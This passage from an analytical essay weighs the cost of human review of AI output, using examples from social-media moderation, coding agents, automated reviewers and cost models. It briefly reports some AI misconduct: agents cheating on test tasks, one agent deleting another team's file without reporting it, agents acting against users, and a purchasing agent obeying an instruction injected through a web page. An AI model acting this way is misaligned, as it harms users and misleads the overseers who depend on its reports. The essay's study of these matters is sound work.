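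The detailed figures on appeals date from the first half of 2025 and mostly concern older tools. Meta reversed 4.1 percent of automated actions across Facebook and Instagram. Automated systems made 94 percent of removals for nudity, and users won 55 percent of their appeals against those removals. People made most of the decisions on bullying and on violence and incitement, where users won 17 percent and 16 percent of appeals respectively. The human reviewers may have been more accurate, or the people who hear appeals may be more reluctant to overrule a colleague than a classifier. Mistakes about nudity may also be easier to recognise.

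The differences between languages are larger and harder to explain. On Facebook, Meta later reversed 24.7 percent of automated removals in Maltese, 23.1 percent in Italian and 20.6 percent in Spanish, but only 6.4 percent in Estonian and 5.9 percent in Slovenian. Spanish had 3,045 reviewers and Estonian had three, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't account for the pattern. A low rate can mean that the software is accurate in that language or that few people appeal. Meta calls the measure only "directionally" useful, since it restores some posts that were correctly removed and never restores some that were wrongly removed.

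Independent dispute bodies have been much harsher. They sent Facebook 491 decisions in the first half of 2025 and reversed the platform in 295 of them, or 60 percent. Meta reports that it implemented the rulings in 32 percent of disputes. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that one such body ruled against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its decisions. Some of those were defaults, issued because the platform had not supplied the content. People who pursue a case that far tend to have good reason to, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary removals are wrong.

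Users may also find it too hard to complain, in which case counts of successful appeals miss some of the errors. The European Commission's preliminary view is that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions do not comply with EU law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. At that rate, about 2.5 million of its roughly 105 million automated removals in those six months were mistakes.

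### Cost or accuracy?

Replacing human reviewers with AI could save Meta billions of dollars a year, four people familiar with the plans told the Financial Times, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). heise online adds that informants saw the change mainly as a way to help fund Meta's enormous spending on AI. Meta denies this and says it wants better decisions.

A saving of "billions" looks high if it includes only reviewers' wages. At $160 a shift and 250 shifts a year, a reviewer costs $40,000 a year, so saving $2 billion a year would mean replacing 50,000 reviewers. Meta's report puts everyone who works on safety and security at about 40,000, and many of those aren't reviewers. The sources could still be right if vendors charge Meta far more than $20 an hour, or if the figure includes people Meta would otherwise have had to hire. Even $2 billion a year would cover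 little of the "hundreds of billions" that Social Media Today says Meta is investing in AI. Social Media Today suggests another motive for Meta, the need to show what its AI can do by using it in its own business.

Accounts conflict on whether Meta replaced human reviewers before or after the tests it now cites. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of half the requests to 2025, and the tests that found 13 percent fewer errors to the period since March 2026. On those dates, Meta replaced many reviewers before it had this evidence. The Chinese account places the replacement in 2026, which would fit Meta's promise to test first. Some employees complain that the company is moving too fast, hides harmless posts by mistake and lacks good measures of performance, but Meta rejects the criticism.

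Moving work to other countries is better evidence of a cost motive, because a more accurate model is no reason to relocate the remaining human jobs. But AI did not cause all of the decline. Meta decided in January 2025 to allow more speech on its platforms, and a platform with fewer rules to enforce needs fewer reviewers. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a report from Denmark's ministry of higher education and science, cites a study by the group Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025 as a result of changes in policy and approach.

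Cost was probably a large part of Meta's decision to replace reviewers, since the price gap was about a hundredfold and the company was trying to cut staff at the same time. But a company that cared only about quality would also replace reviewers wherever the models are more accurate. If Meta replaced reviewers even for types of content where models do worse than people, accuracy would not explain those replacements. There could be several such types even if the models make 13 percent fewer errors on average.

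### The work that people keep

Meta says people will continue to make the riskiest decisions, such as those on reports to law enforcement and on appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. If these decisions are wrong, a person may lose a business page or face a police inquiry. Specialists will also design, train and evaluate the systems.

EU law requires some of the remaining human work, because platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone. People also review every formal notice of illegal content that Facebook receives under the Digital Services Act, although repeat notices get the original decision. Facebook received about 654,000 such notices in the first half of 2025. Even at ten minutes each, reviewing them would cost $2.2 million at $20 an hour, less than 2 percent of the half-year cost of the present 7,932 reviewers at the same rate.

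Child safety is more contested. In *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026), someone who used to train people for Meta says human reviewers remain essential. Meta counters that models can spare people from repeatedly viewing graphic material. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, also see this as a possible benefit, along with fewer wrongful removals and clearer explanations to users. They say these benefits depend on the systems meeting Meta's goals, and warn that the approach carries risks.

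Models can help most in languages with the fewest human reviewers. In 2025 Meta had one reviewer for Maltese, three each for Estonian and Latvian, and none for Irish. Three reviewers cannot cover every night, however efficiently they work. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, but the shortage of reviewers who speak the smaller languages makes it difficult to check how well the systems work in them.

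### Why a post is not a robotaxi

Moderation needs less spare reviewing capacity than remote assistance for self-driving cars. A car waiting for advice may block an ambulance, so its operator has to pay for spare staff. Posts can wait in a queue, and if too many arrive at once, the platform can leave the least urgent ones unreviewed. A platform can therefore also lower its review rate without any visible sign of trouble.

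Each decision about a post is also small, and most mistakes can be reversed. The median appeal on Facebook and Instagram takes 0.9 hours. But restoring a post doesn't give back the audience it lost while it was down, and nobody can undo the harm of a threat or a video of abuse that thousands of people have already seen. Errors also aren't always independent, because faulty software can repeat the same mistake across a whole platform instead of misjudging posts one at a time, as a tired reviewer does. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake.

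The most important difference is that a remote assistant helps software that drives nearly all the time, while a moderator who read a reported insult and decided whether to remove it was doing the whole job, much as a taxi driver does. Replacing that moderator with a model automates the job, and human oversight begins only afterwards. Other moderators were already overseeing software, because they confirmed or rejected what a classifier had flagged. The published staff totals combine the two groups, so a fall of 23 or 41 percent in moderators could mean a much larger or smaller fall in oversight.

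Auditing the models' decisions is oversight in the full sense, and it is expensive compared with running the models. If auditors check one decision in every hundred, at 40 cents per check, auditing adds an average of 0.4 cents per decision, more than three times what the model costs to run.

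## Software agents with cheap runs and expensive checking

A moderator can judge a post in about a minute, but a developer may need half an hour to check a few hundred lines of code written by an AI agent. Suppose the agent's run costs $5 in tokens and tools, and the developer costs $80 an hour. The review then costs $40, or 89 percent of the $45 total. Halving the price of tokens would cut the total by less than 6 percent, while halving the review time would cut it by 44 percent.

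These prices are assumptions, but $5 is not low for routine work. At the average price and request size that OpenRouter reported for agents in autumn 2026, $5 would buy nearly 500 requests. A frontier model would use up the $5 in far fewer requests, but a run would have to cost $40 before computing cost as much as the reviewer. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had agents in use or in trials. Teams that had chosen the most powerful models available to them described running costs as negligible compared with the cost of having doctors or senior engineers do the work.

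### The bill for one task

The full cost also includes human time before and after the review. In the table below, one run in five fails review, and the developer then discards the result and starts again with the same instructions. Each accepted task therefore takes 1.25 runs on average.

| Part of the task | Time or price | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the instructions | 9 minutes, once | $12.00 |
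| Tokens and tools | $5 per run | $6.25 |
| Approving actions during the run | 3 minutes per run | $5.00 |
| Reviewing the result | 30 minutes per run | $50.00 |
| Repairing small faults in the accepted result | 6 minutes, once | $8.00 |
| Total | | $81.25 |

Human time makes up 92 percent of this average cost. Oversight makes up 78 percent, since it excludes the time spent writing instructions, which is part of doing the work. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that total doesn't separate checking from instructing, so it doesn't measure oversight alone.

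A failed run wastes $5 of computing and $44 of the developer's time, so a more expensive model can save money. If a model costs twice as much per run but fails half as often, an accepted task costs $80 instead of $81.25. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models from the leading vendors, and the few that chose open ones did so mainly because of very high volumes or rules about sharing data.

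### How far agents run alone

Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents, and 86 of the replies concerned systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 percent said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent said fewer than five. The interviewed teams paid for human attention to get reliability, limiting the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and long runs took too much time.

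Only 31 people answered the question about how they judged whether an agent worked. Human evaluation was the most common method, used by 74 percent of them. The paper calls this primary reliance, but respondents could choose several methods, and about half also used a model as a judge. The answers cover testing during development as well as checks on live work, so the 74 percent figure does not measure how often people review an agent's live work.

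The survey closed in October 2025, and agents have since worked alone for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. For the longest 0.1% of turns, the time rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so most users were still closely involved in the work.

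### Approvals and the switch to automatic

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each action. According to Anthropic, users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Still, at five seconds per request, a user could review 36 requests in the three minutes given in the table and would refuse about one.

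Reviewing plans looks like a better use of the developer's attention. Reading a plan for two minutes costs $2.67, and rejecting it can stop the agent before it has spent much on the wrong approach. Finding the same mistake in a finished run would take $44 of the developer's time.

Many users stop answering permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had reached 750 sessions. By mid-2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. When Anthropic made its automated check the default, it replaced a human check that many users had already stopped doing.

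Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. Only some interruptions are checks. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction in about a third, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

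Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some form in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, and mistakes are harder to spot.

Results can improve even as people intervene less. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. The review rate in the cost formula fell because the agent needed less help, though staff may also have grown more confident in it.

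Saving time on approvals can create more work for code reviewers. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague usually reviews before they are merged. Heavier users may have adopted the check first, which could explain the difference, but if the check does raise output, reviewers have more to read.

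### Choosing which results to check

An operator that can't review everything needs to know which results are likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well 16 AI systems could help an operator choose which results to review. Each system answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and assigned the others to a clinician. They chose the threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the rest.

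The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = (1 − r)·a + r·h

where r is the review rate, a is the system's accuracy on the answers that nobody reviews, and h is the clinician's accuracy. No clinicians took part. The evaluation assumed that they would be right 90 percent of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the arrangement was at least 76 percent reliable required human review of 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes than GPT-5.4's was. By the formula, about 84 percent of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78 percent of GPT-5.4's.

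At $5 a run and $40 a review, the average cost would be $20.68 with GPT-5.4 and $16.84 with Sonnet 5, compared with $45 if every run were reviewed. Even with Sonnet 5, review would make up 70 percent of the cost.

The gap between the two systems is less precise than it looks, because a threshold can only fall between confidence levels that a system outputs. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate when run alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better indicator of which answers were correct. Yet 61.9 percent of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with only 33.9 percent of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest workable threshold made it far more reliable than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and it could meet the target only if every answer was reviewed.

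Raising the reliability target quickly removes the saving. At a target of 85 percent, clinicians had to review more than 90 percent of every system's answers. A target above 90 percent was impossible because the clinicians were assumed to be only 90 percent accurate. How much reliability is worth paying for depends on what an error costs, which the next section covers.

### Code review where AI writes most of the code

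Programming is an example of output growing faster than the supply of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of new pull requests written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent.

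| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

(The numbers of pull requests and reviewers are on a scale where early 2025 is 100.)

The review rate fell, but total human review rose. If all the figures start from about the same date, people reviewed 89 pull requests before and 211 afterwards. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

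As far as the study shows, the company wanted more output, not savings on reviewers' wages. It ran short of people to check the work, and late in the period it began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The share of merged changes that were later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it would not reveal faults that nobody had noticed yet or code that had become harder to maintain.

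Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, which would cost $480 to $800 a week at $80 an hour. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of automated reviewers, cites an older range of 10 to 15 percent of working time, or 4 to 6 hours of a 40-hour week. The survey's figure may be higher partly because everyone in its sample had recently commented on a repository.

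Of the developers who responded, 56 percent said keeping up with the volume of review had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Nearly half said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19 percent said this happened less often. Only 9 percent of the people invited took part, and developers with too much to review may have been more likely to respond.

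Agents' pull requests also wait longer for a reviewer. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* describes a dataset from 4,800 engineering teams in 42 countries. Larridin, another software vendor, quotes the waiting times as 1,055 minutes (nearly 18 hours) for agents' pull requests and 201 minutes for those written without AI. Some of the difference could come from agents submitting code at night, when nobody is awake to read it. Reviewers may also prefer to help a colleague who is waiting.

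Larridin also cites figures from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code. At the median team, activity rose 15 percent in a year on the branches where developers write new features, but fell 7 percent on the main branch, where finished code is merged into the shared version of the product.

In open-source projects, the person who runs the agent often leaves the review to someone else. A contributor can spend $5 on a run and leave a volunteer with half an hour of reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 survey of reviewers, found that 60.7 percent considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, including 25.9 percent who considered them a major problem. Robotaxi companies similarly shift work to others when firefighters move their stalled cars.

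*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a rate that hardly changed between early 2024 and mid-2026. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave every contributor equal weight, which means a small number of very productive contributors accounted for it. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate dropped below 30 percent.

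### Why review may outgrow the task

Counting pull requests understates the work if each one takes longer to understand. *Balancing Agent Autonomy and Verification Cost* (Ou, 2026) argues that the cost of checking rises sharply as agents become more autonomous, because people have to work out what happened and why, as well as check that the output is correct. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes a "verification tax", in which people spend some or all of the time saved in drafting on reconstructing the reasoning and testing the claims.

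An agent's run is hard to review because its decisions depend on one another. If the agent misreads its instructions early on, every later step may be consistent with the mistake and look sensible, so the reviewer finds the fault only by going back to the start. Ten steps contain 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 steps contain 190, so in the worst case doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the work of checking it. Actual review work should grow far more slowly, because the steps in most pairs are unrelated.

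Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of agent systems. The error typically entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67 percent of the run's length. A reviewer starting from the failure would have to go back about 13 steps in a 20-step run and about 134 in a 200-step run. Longer runs are therefore harder to check, but the distance grows only in proportion to the run's length.

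Failed runs are a stronger reason for review time to grow faster than task length. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of getting through each hour of work without a serious error, and a person needs 30 minutes to review that hour. A one-hour task takes 1.25 attempts on average, or 38 minutes of review. A four-hour task succeeds only 41 percent of the time, so it takes 2.44 attempts on average. Each attempt needs two hours of review, for a total of 4.9 hours, which is nearly eight times as much review for a task four times as long.

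If the developer instead divides the work into four one-hour tasks and reviews each before the next begins, the total is 2.5 hours. Frequent checks can therefore take less time in total than a single check at the end, which may be one reason the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey kept their agents' runs short. The advantage shrinks as models become more reliable over long tasks, or if the reviewer can recognise an unusable result within a few minutes.

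Evidence from actual reviews is mixed. In a study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers also commented slightly more, but the number of rounds of revision didn't rise, which suggests that the code took longer to understand rather than that it was worse. The changes the company labeled as AI-written might also have been harder in other ways.

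In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49 percent of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26 percent said less often. One developer had asked authors about their code and been told that the AI had done it and they had left it that way. A reviewer in that position has to work out the reasons alone. But 47 percent of respondents said that written descriptions of changes now lacked needed context less often, and 20 percent said more often. Agents readily write long explanations, so working out the reasons for a change may become less work for reviewers, as long as the explanation matches what the code does.

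### Tests, proofs and other cheap checks

A reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct a run if there is another way to establish that the result is right. In programming, a compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests run the program on cases with known answers and check that the results match. Somebody has to write the tests, but running them again costs almost nothing. Like a machine in the cost formula, they have a fixed cost that is spread over all their uses.

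Suppose tests catch four out of five failed runs in the earlier example before a person looks at them. An accepted task then costs $73.25 instead of $81.25. The saving is small because the developer still spends 30 minutes reviewing every run that passes the tests. If the tests are good enough for the developer to rely on them more and cut that review to 10 minutes, the cost falls to $45.25, with most of the total saving coming from the shorter review.

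Computer-checked proofs reduce human checking the most. A proof checker is a program that confirms every logical step of a formal proof. A person has to check that the statement being proved is the intended one, but doesn't have to read the proof. If an agent writes a proof ten times as long, checking it takes more computing but no more human time. Programmers can use the same method to prove that code meets an exact specification. Few commercial programs have such a specification, and writing one can take longer than reading the code.

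Tests cover only what their writers thought of. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly all users viewed their mail. The team noticed only after it had merged the code. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can also repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

Outside programming and mathematics, cheap checks are rare. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, where a mistake may become apparent only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Only some legal checks are cheap. Frey recounts how the firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with citations that AI had invented, which opposing lawyers found before the firm did. A database search can show in seconds that a cited case doesn't exist, but a lawyer still has to decide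 whether a real case supports the argument.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model that reads another model's work and comments on it, approves it or blocks it. A review that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs about 1.2 cents at the price of OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna. With a model 50 times as expensive, it would cost 62 cents, compared with $40 for the developer.

The larger cost of an automated reviewer is the time developers spend on its comments. If it leaves six comments and a developer spends a minute on each, that time costs $8. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, which analysed 54,713 comments by three such reviewers on GitHub, notes that developers still have to validate and resolve a substantial portion of them. Automated review saves human time only if dealing with its comments takes less time than the reading it replaces.

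The survey by Newman and colleagues gives reason for doubt. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78 percent) and faster (68 percent). Yet those who used AI found keeping up with the volume no easier, and on average slightly harder. Overloaded reviewers are probably the most likely to adopt it, so the tool may not be the cause. Faster reviews also don't shorten the queue if the number of changes grows even faster.

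Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that people must not review the code they write. Whether this is safe depends partly on how often the automated reviewer misses the agents' errors.

Suppose an agent gets one task in ten wrong, and the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, 2 percent of tasks end with an undetected error. Now suppose half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so the figure rises to 6 percent. Tests on ordinary errors wouldn't reveal the difference, because the reviewer would still catch four out of five.

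Two copies of one model can make the same mistake because they learned from the same data, and different models can do so if they lack the same information. Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI misses context in old codebases when writing and reviewing code, for example when a company has replaced an old pattern but left it in much of the code. Using a second vendor's model wouldn't supply that context.

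Reviewers can catch more problems when they have more information. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the automated check in Claude Code by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context about the systems it was protecting, and the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

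In 72 percent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. They conclude that independent judges reading this evidence could have caught most of the failures. However, they based this on an assessment of which controls would have applied and did not test working judges, and the AI model that annotated the runs could have blind spots.

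Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have people look for errors of this kind. A model scores its confidence in each result, and experts check the low-scoring results and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. A result with an error that both models share would probably score high, so a person would see it only if it were in the random sample.

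## How much checking a cost-minimising operator buys

A review pays for itself when the loss it prevents is larger, on average, than what it costs. An operator that looks only at its own costs will therefore review an action if

p·d·L > t·w

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and L is what the error would cost the operator. The right-hand side is the cost of one review, which is handling time multiplied by the wage. The rule leaves out good work that a reviewer wrongly rejects, so it somewhat overstates the value of review.

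### The loss at which a review breaks even

Suppose a review takes 20 minutes of a $30-an-hour reviewer's time, so it costs $10, and catches 70% of errors. The table shows how large L must be at three error rates. These rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, and measure how often an agent cheated on a task instead of doing it properly.

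| Model | Test runs in which it cheated | Loss at which a $10 review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $1,786 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $179 |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $28 |

Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models. Grok had the second highest (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). The tests used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

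These rates come from test scenarios, and a company's own tasks may offer more or fewer chances to cheat. An agent that never cheats can also make honest mistakes. Field data don't yet give a better estimate of p. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but nobody knows how many runs produced them.

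The rule gives very different thresholds for the earlier examples. If one run in five fails and the reviewer catches 70 percent of failures, a $40 code review breaks even when a failure would cost the operator $286. A fault that reaches customers can easily cost that much. At the same catch rate, a 40-cent review of a moderation model that gets 8.7 percent of decisions wrong breaks even when an error would cost $6.57. A wrongly removed post rarely costs the platform that much, though it may cost the author much more.

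A more reliable model weakens the case for review only if its tasks stay the same. If an operator replaces a model that has an 8 percent error rate with one that has a 0.8 percent rate, then gives it work in which each error costs ten times as much, it has as much reason to review as before.

The cost of a review also depends on the other drafts waiting. In *Queue & AI* (2026), time spent checking one draft delays the rest, so a reviewer should check only drafts whose risk exceeds a threshold. If the delay adds $5 to a $10 review, the break-even loss rises by half. An operator following this rule would check less when its staff are busiest.

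If d falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the break-even loss doubles and a cost-minimising operator buys fewer reviews, whereas an operator that has to meet a reliability target needs more. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed accuracy of their clinicians from 90 to 80 percent, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points to 76 percent. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), d is not constant because reviewers become less reliable as they receive more requests, so the best escalation threshold depends on their workload.

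### When errors spread

The rule treats each action separately, but one error can lead to many. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and makes forty purchases at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

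In their model, the operator leaves a share u of the agent's actions unreviewed, so the review rate is 1 − u. If c now stands for the cost of one review and h for the average harm from an unreviewed action, the expected cost per action is

T(u) = c(1 − u) + h·u·(1 + β·u)

The first term is the cost of the reviews. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, and β measures how strongly errors spread between them. If β is zero, the operator should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't.

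When errors spread, a small increase in u saves review at a rate of c and adds harm at a rate of h + 2βhu. The added harm grows with u, so total cost is lowest where the two are equal:

h + 2βhu = c, which gives u = (c − h)/(2βh)

An answer below zero means reviewing everything, and one above 1 means reviewing nothing. With β at 1.5, the results are:

| Harm per unreviewed action, relative to the cost of a review | Best share to leave unreviewed |
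|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 100% |
| 0.3 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 8% |
| 1 or more | 0% |

Darapaneni and colleagues describe the harm in the 78 percent case as a third of the review cost, but exactly a third would give 67 percent. Under their formula, full autonomy still minimises cost when errors spread if the harm h is no more than c/(1 + 2β), a quarter of the review cost c here, although they write that it does not.

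Choosing the best amount of review may save the operator very little. With a $1 review and 30 cents of harm, reviewing everything costs $1 per action, reviewing nothing costs 75 cents, and the best mix costs 73 cents. Abolishing review would cost the operator only 2 cents more per action than the best mix, and it might save that much by no longer managing reviewers. If the operator bore only five-sixths of the harm, h would fall from 30 cents to 25, and abolishing review would be its cheapest choice.

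When reviews are cheaper, the operator buys more of them. If a review costs 67 cents instead of $1, the cost-minimising review rate rises from 22 to 59 percent, and spending on review rises from 22 cents per action to nearly 40. A tool that shortens reviews could therefore raise oversight's share of running costs.

The formula assumes that a reviewed action does no harm. If reviewers miss 30 percent of errors, and the missed errors don't spread, the best review rate in the 78 percent case falls from 22 to 12 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so its numbers are illustrative. The direction of its results depends less on the exact formula. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses more general cost curves and also finds that the best level of automation falls when failures are more likely, more severe or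 quicker to spread, and when oversight is cheaper.

To size the whole budget, Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a computer security result that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. Under broad assumptions, the optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. This limit suits spending that an operator can increase gradually, with each extra dollar achieving less. It doesn't suit a single review well, because the operator buys the whole review or none of it. If an action carries an expected loss of $1, a 50-cent review that catches 70 percent of errors exceeds the limit but still saves 20 cents.

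### A simulation of more expensive human control

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, simulated a project that switches between a person working with AI assistance and an AI working alone. Each incident makes further incidents more likely for a while, and human checking weakens this effect. They trained a program to decide how hard the person should check and when to hand over control, counting the costs of human time, handovers and unstable results. They then varied the fixed cost of having the person in charge. In the runs below, the AI started in control.

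| Fixed cost of human control, relative to the baseline | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under human control | 76.0% | 46.4% | 13.7% |
| Checking effort while in control (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Incidents | 5.05 | 5.40 | 6.20 |
| Final quality of the project | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.30 |

From the first column to the last, the fixed cost rises by two-thirds, but total spending on it falls by 70 percent because human time falls by 82 percent. The person checks harder in the time that remains, but not enough to make up for the lost hours, and incidents rise by 23 percent. In a case like this, the oversight share could fall because people had become more expensive, and anyone looking only at the accounts might mistake this for progress in the software.

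The cost of people had the largest effect when risk was moderate. When incidents triggered others only half as strongly, the AI kept control more than 97 percent of the time whether people were cheap or expensive. When incidents triggered others 1.5 times as strongly, the higher cost reduced human control only from 86.5 to 64.0 percent of the time. An operator facing moderate risk is therefore the most likely to respond to a rise in wages by removing people.

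Yan and colleagues built the assumption that checking prevents incidents into their simulation, so its results aren't evidence for that assumption. Their evidence from real agents supports the narrower claim that incidents cluster. In logs of coding agents and in a separate benchmark, models that included recent incidents predicted later ones better than models that left them out.

### Errors that are cheap to undo

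Sometimes less review is better for everyone. If an agent puts half of all documents in the wrong folder, and moving one back takes $2 worth of the user's time, the expected loss is $1 per document. A $10 review of each document would then waste $9, even if the reviewer caught every mistake.

Such reviews also take time away from more important ones. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues for concentrating review where it improves quality most, and gives the example of a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module and has less time for a fragile one. Suppose 0.8 percent of changes to the reliable module contain an error that costs $50, and 8 percent of changes to the fragile one contain an error that costs $500. With d at 0.7, a review prevents an average loss of 28 cents in the first module and $28 in the second. A company that stopped reviewing the reliable module and moved half of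 the saved time to the fragile one would prevent more loss with a lower review rate.

An error is cheap to undo only if somebody notices it soon enough. A company that pays an invoice twice can usually get the money back if it notices within a week, but may not if the supplier has closed by the time the annual audit finds the mistake. The operator should therefore base L on when it expects to discover the error.

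The operator should also keep some reviews to learn the error rate, p. At $10 each, 200 random reviews a week cost $2,000. They would find about one error a week if the true rate were 0.8 percent and about 11 if it were 8 percent. The break-even rule counts only the errors that these reviews catch, so it leaves out the value of being warned that an agent has become less reliable.

### Two cost curves

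Catalini and colleagues extend the choice from one operator to a whole economy. Their model goes through four steps:

1. Every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Firms automate the task once this cost is lower than a person's wage.
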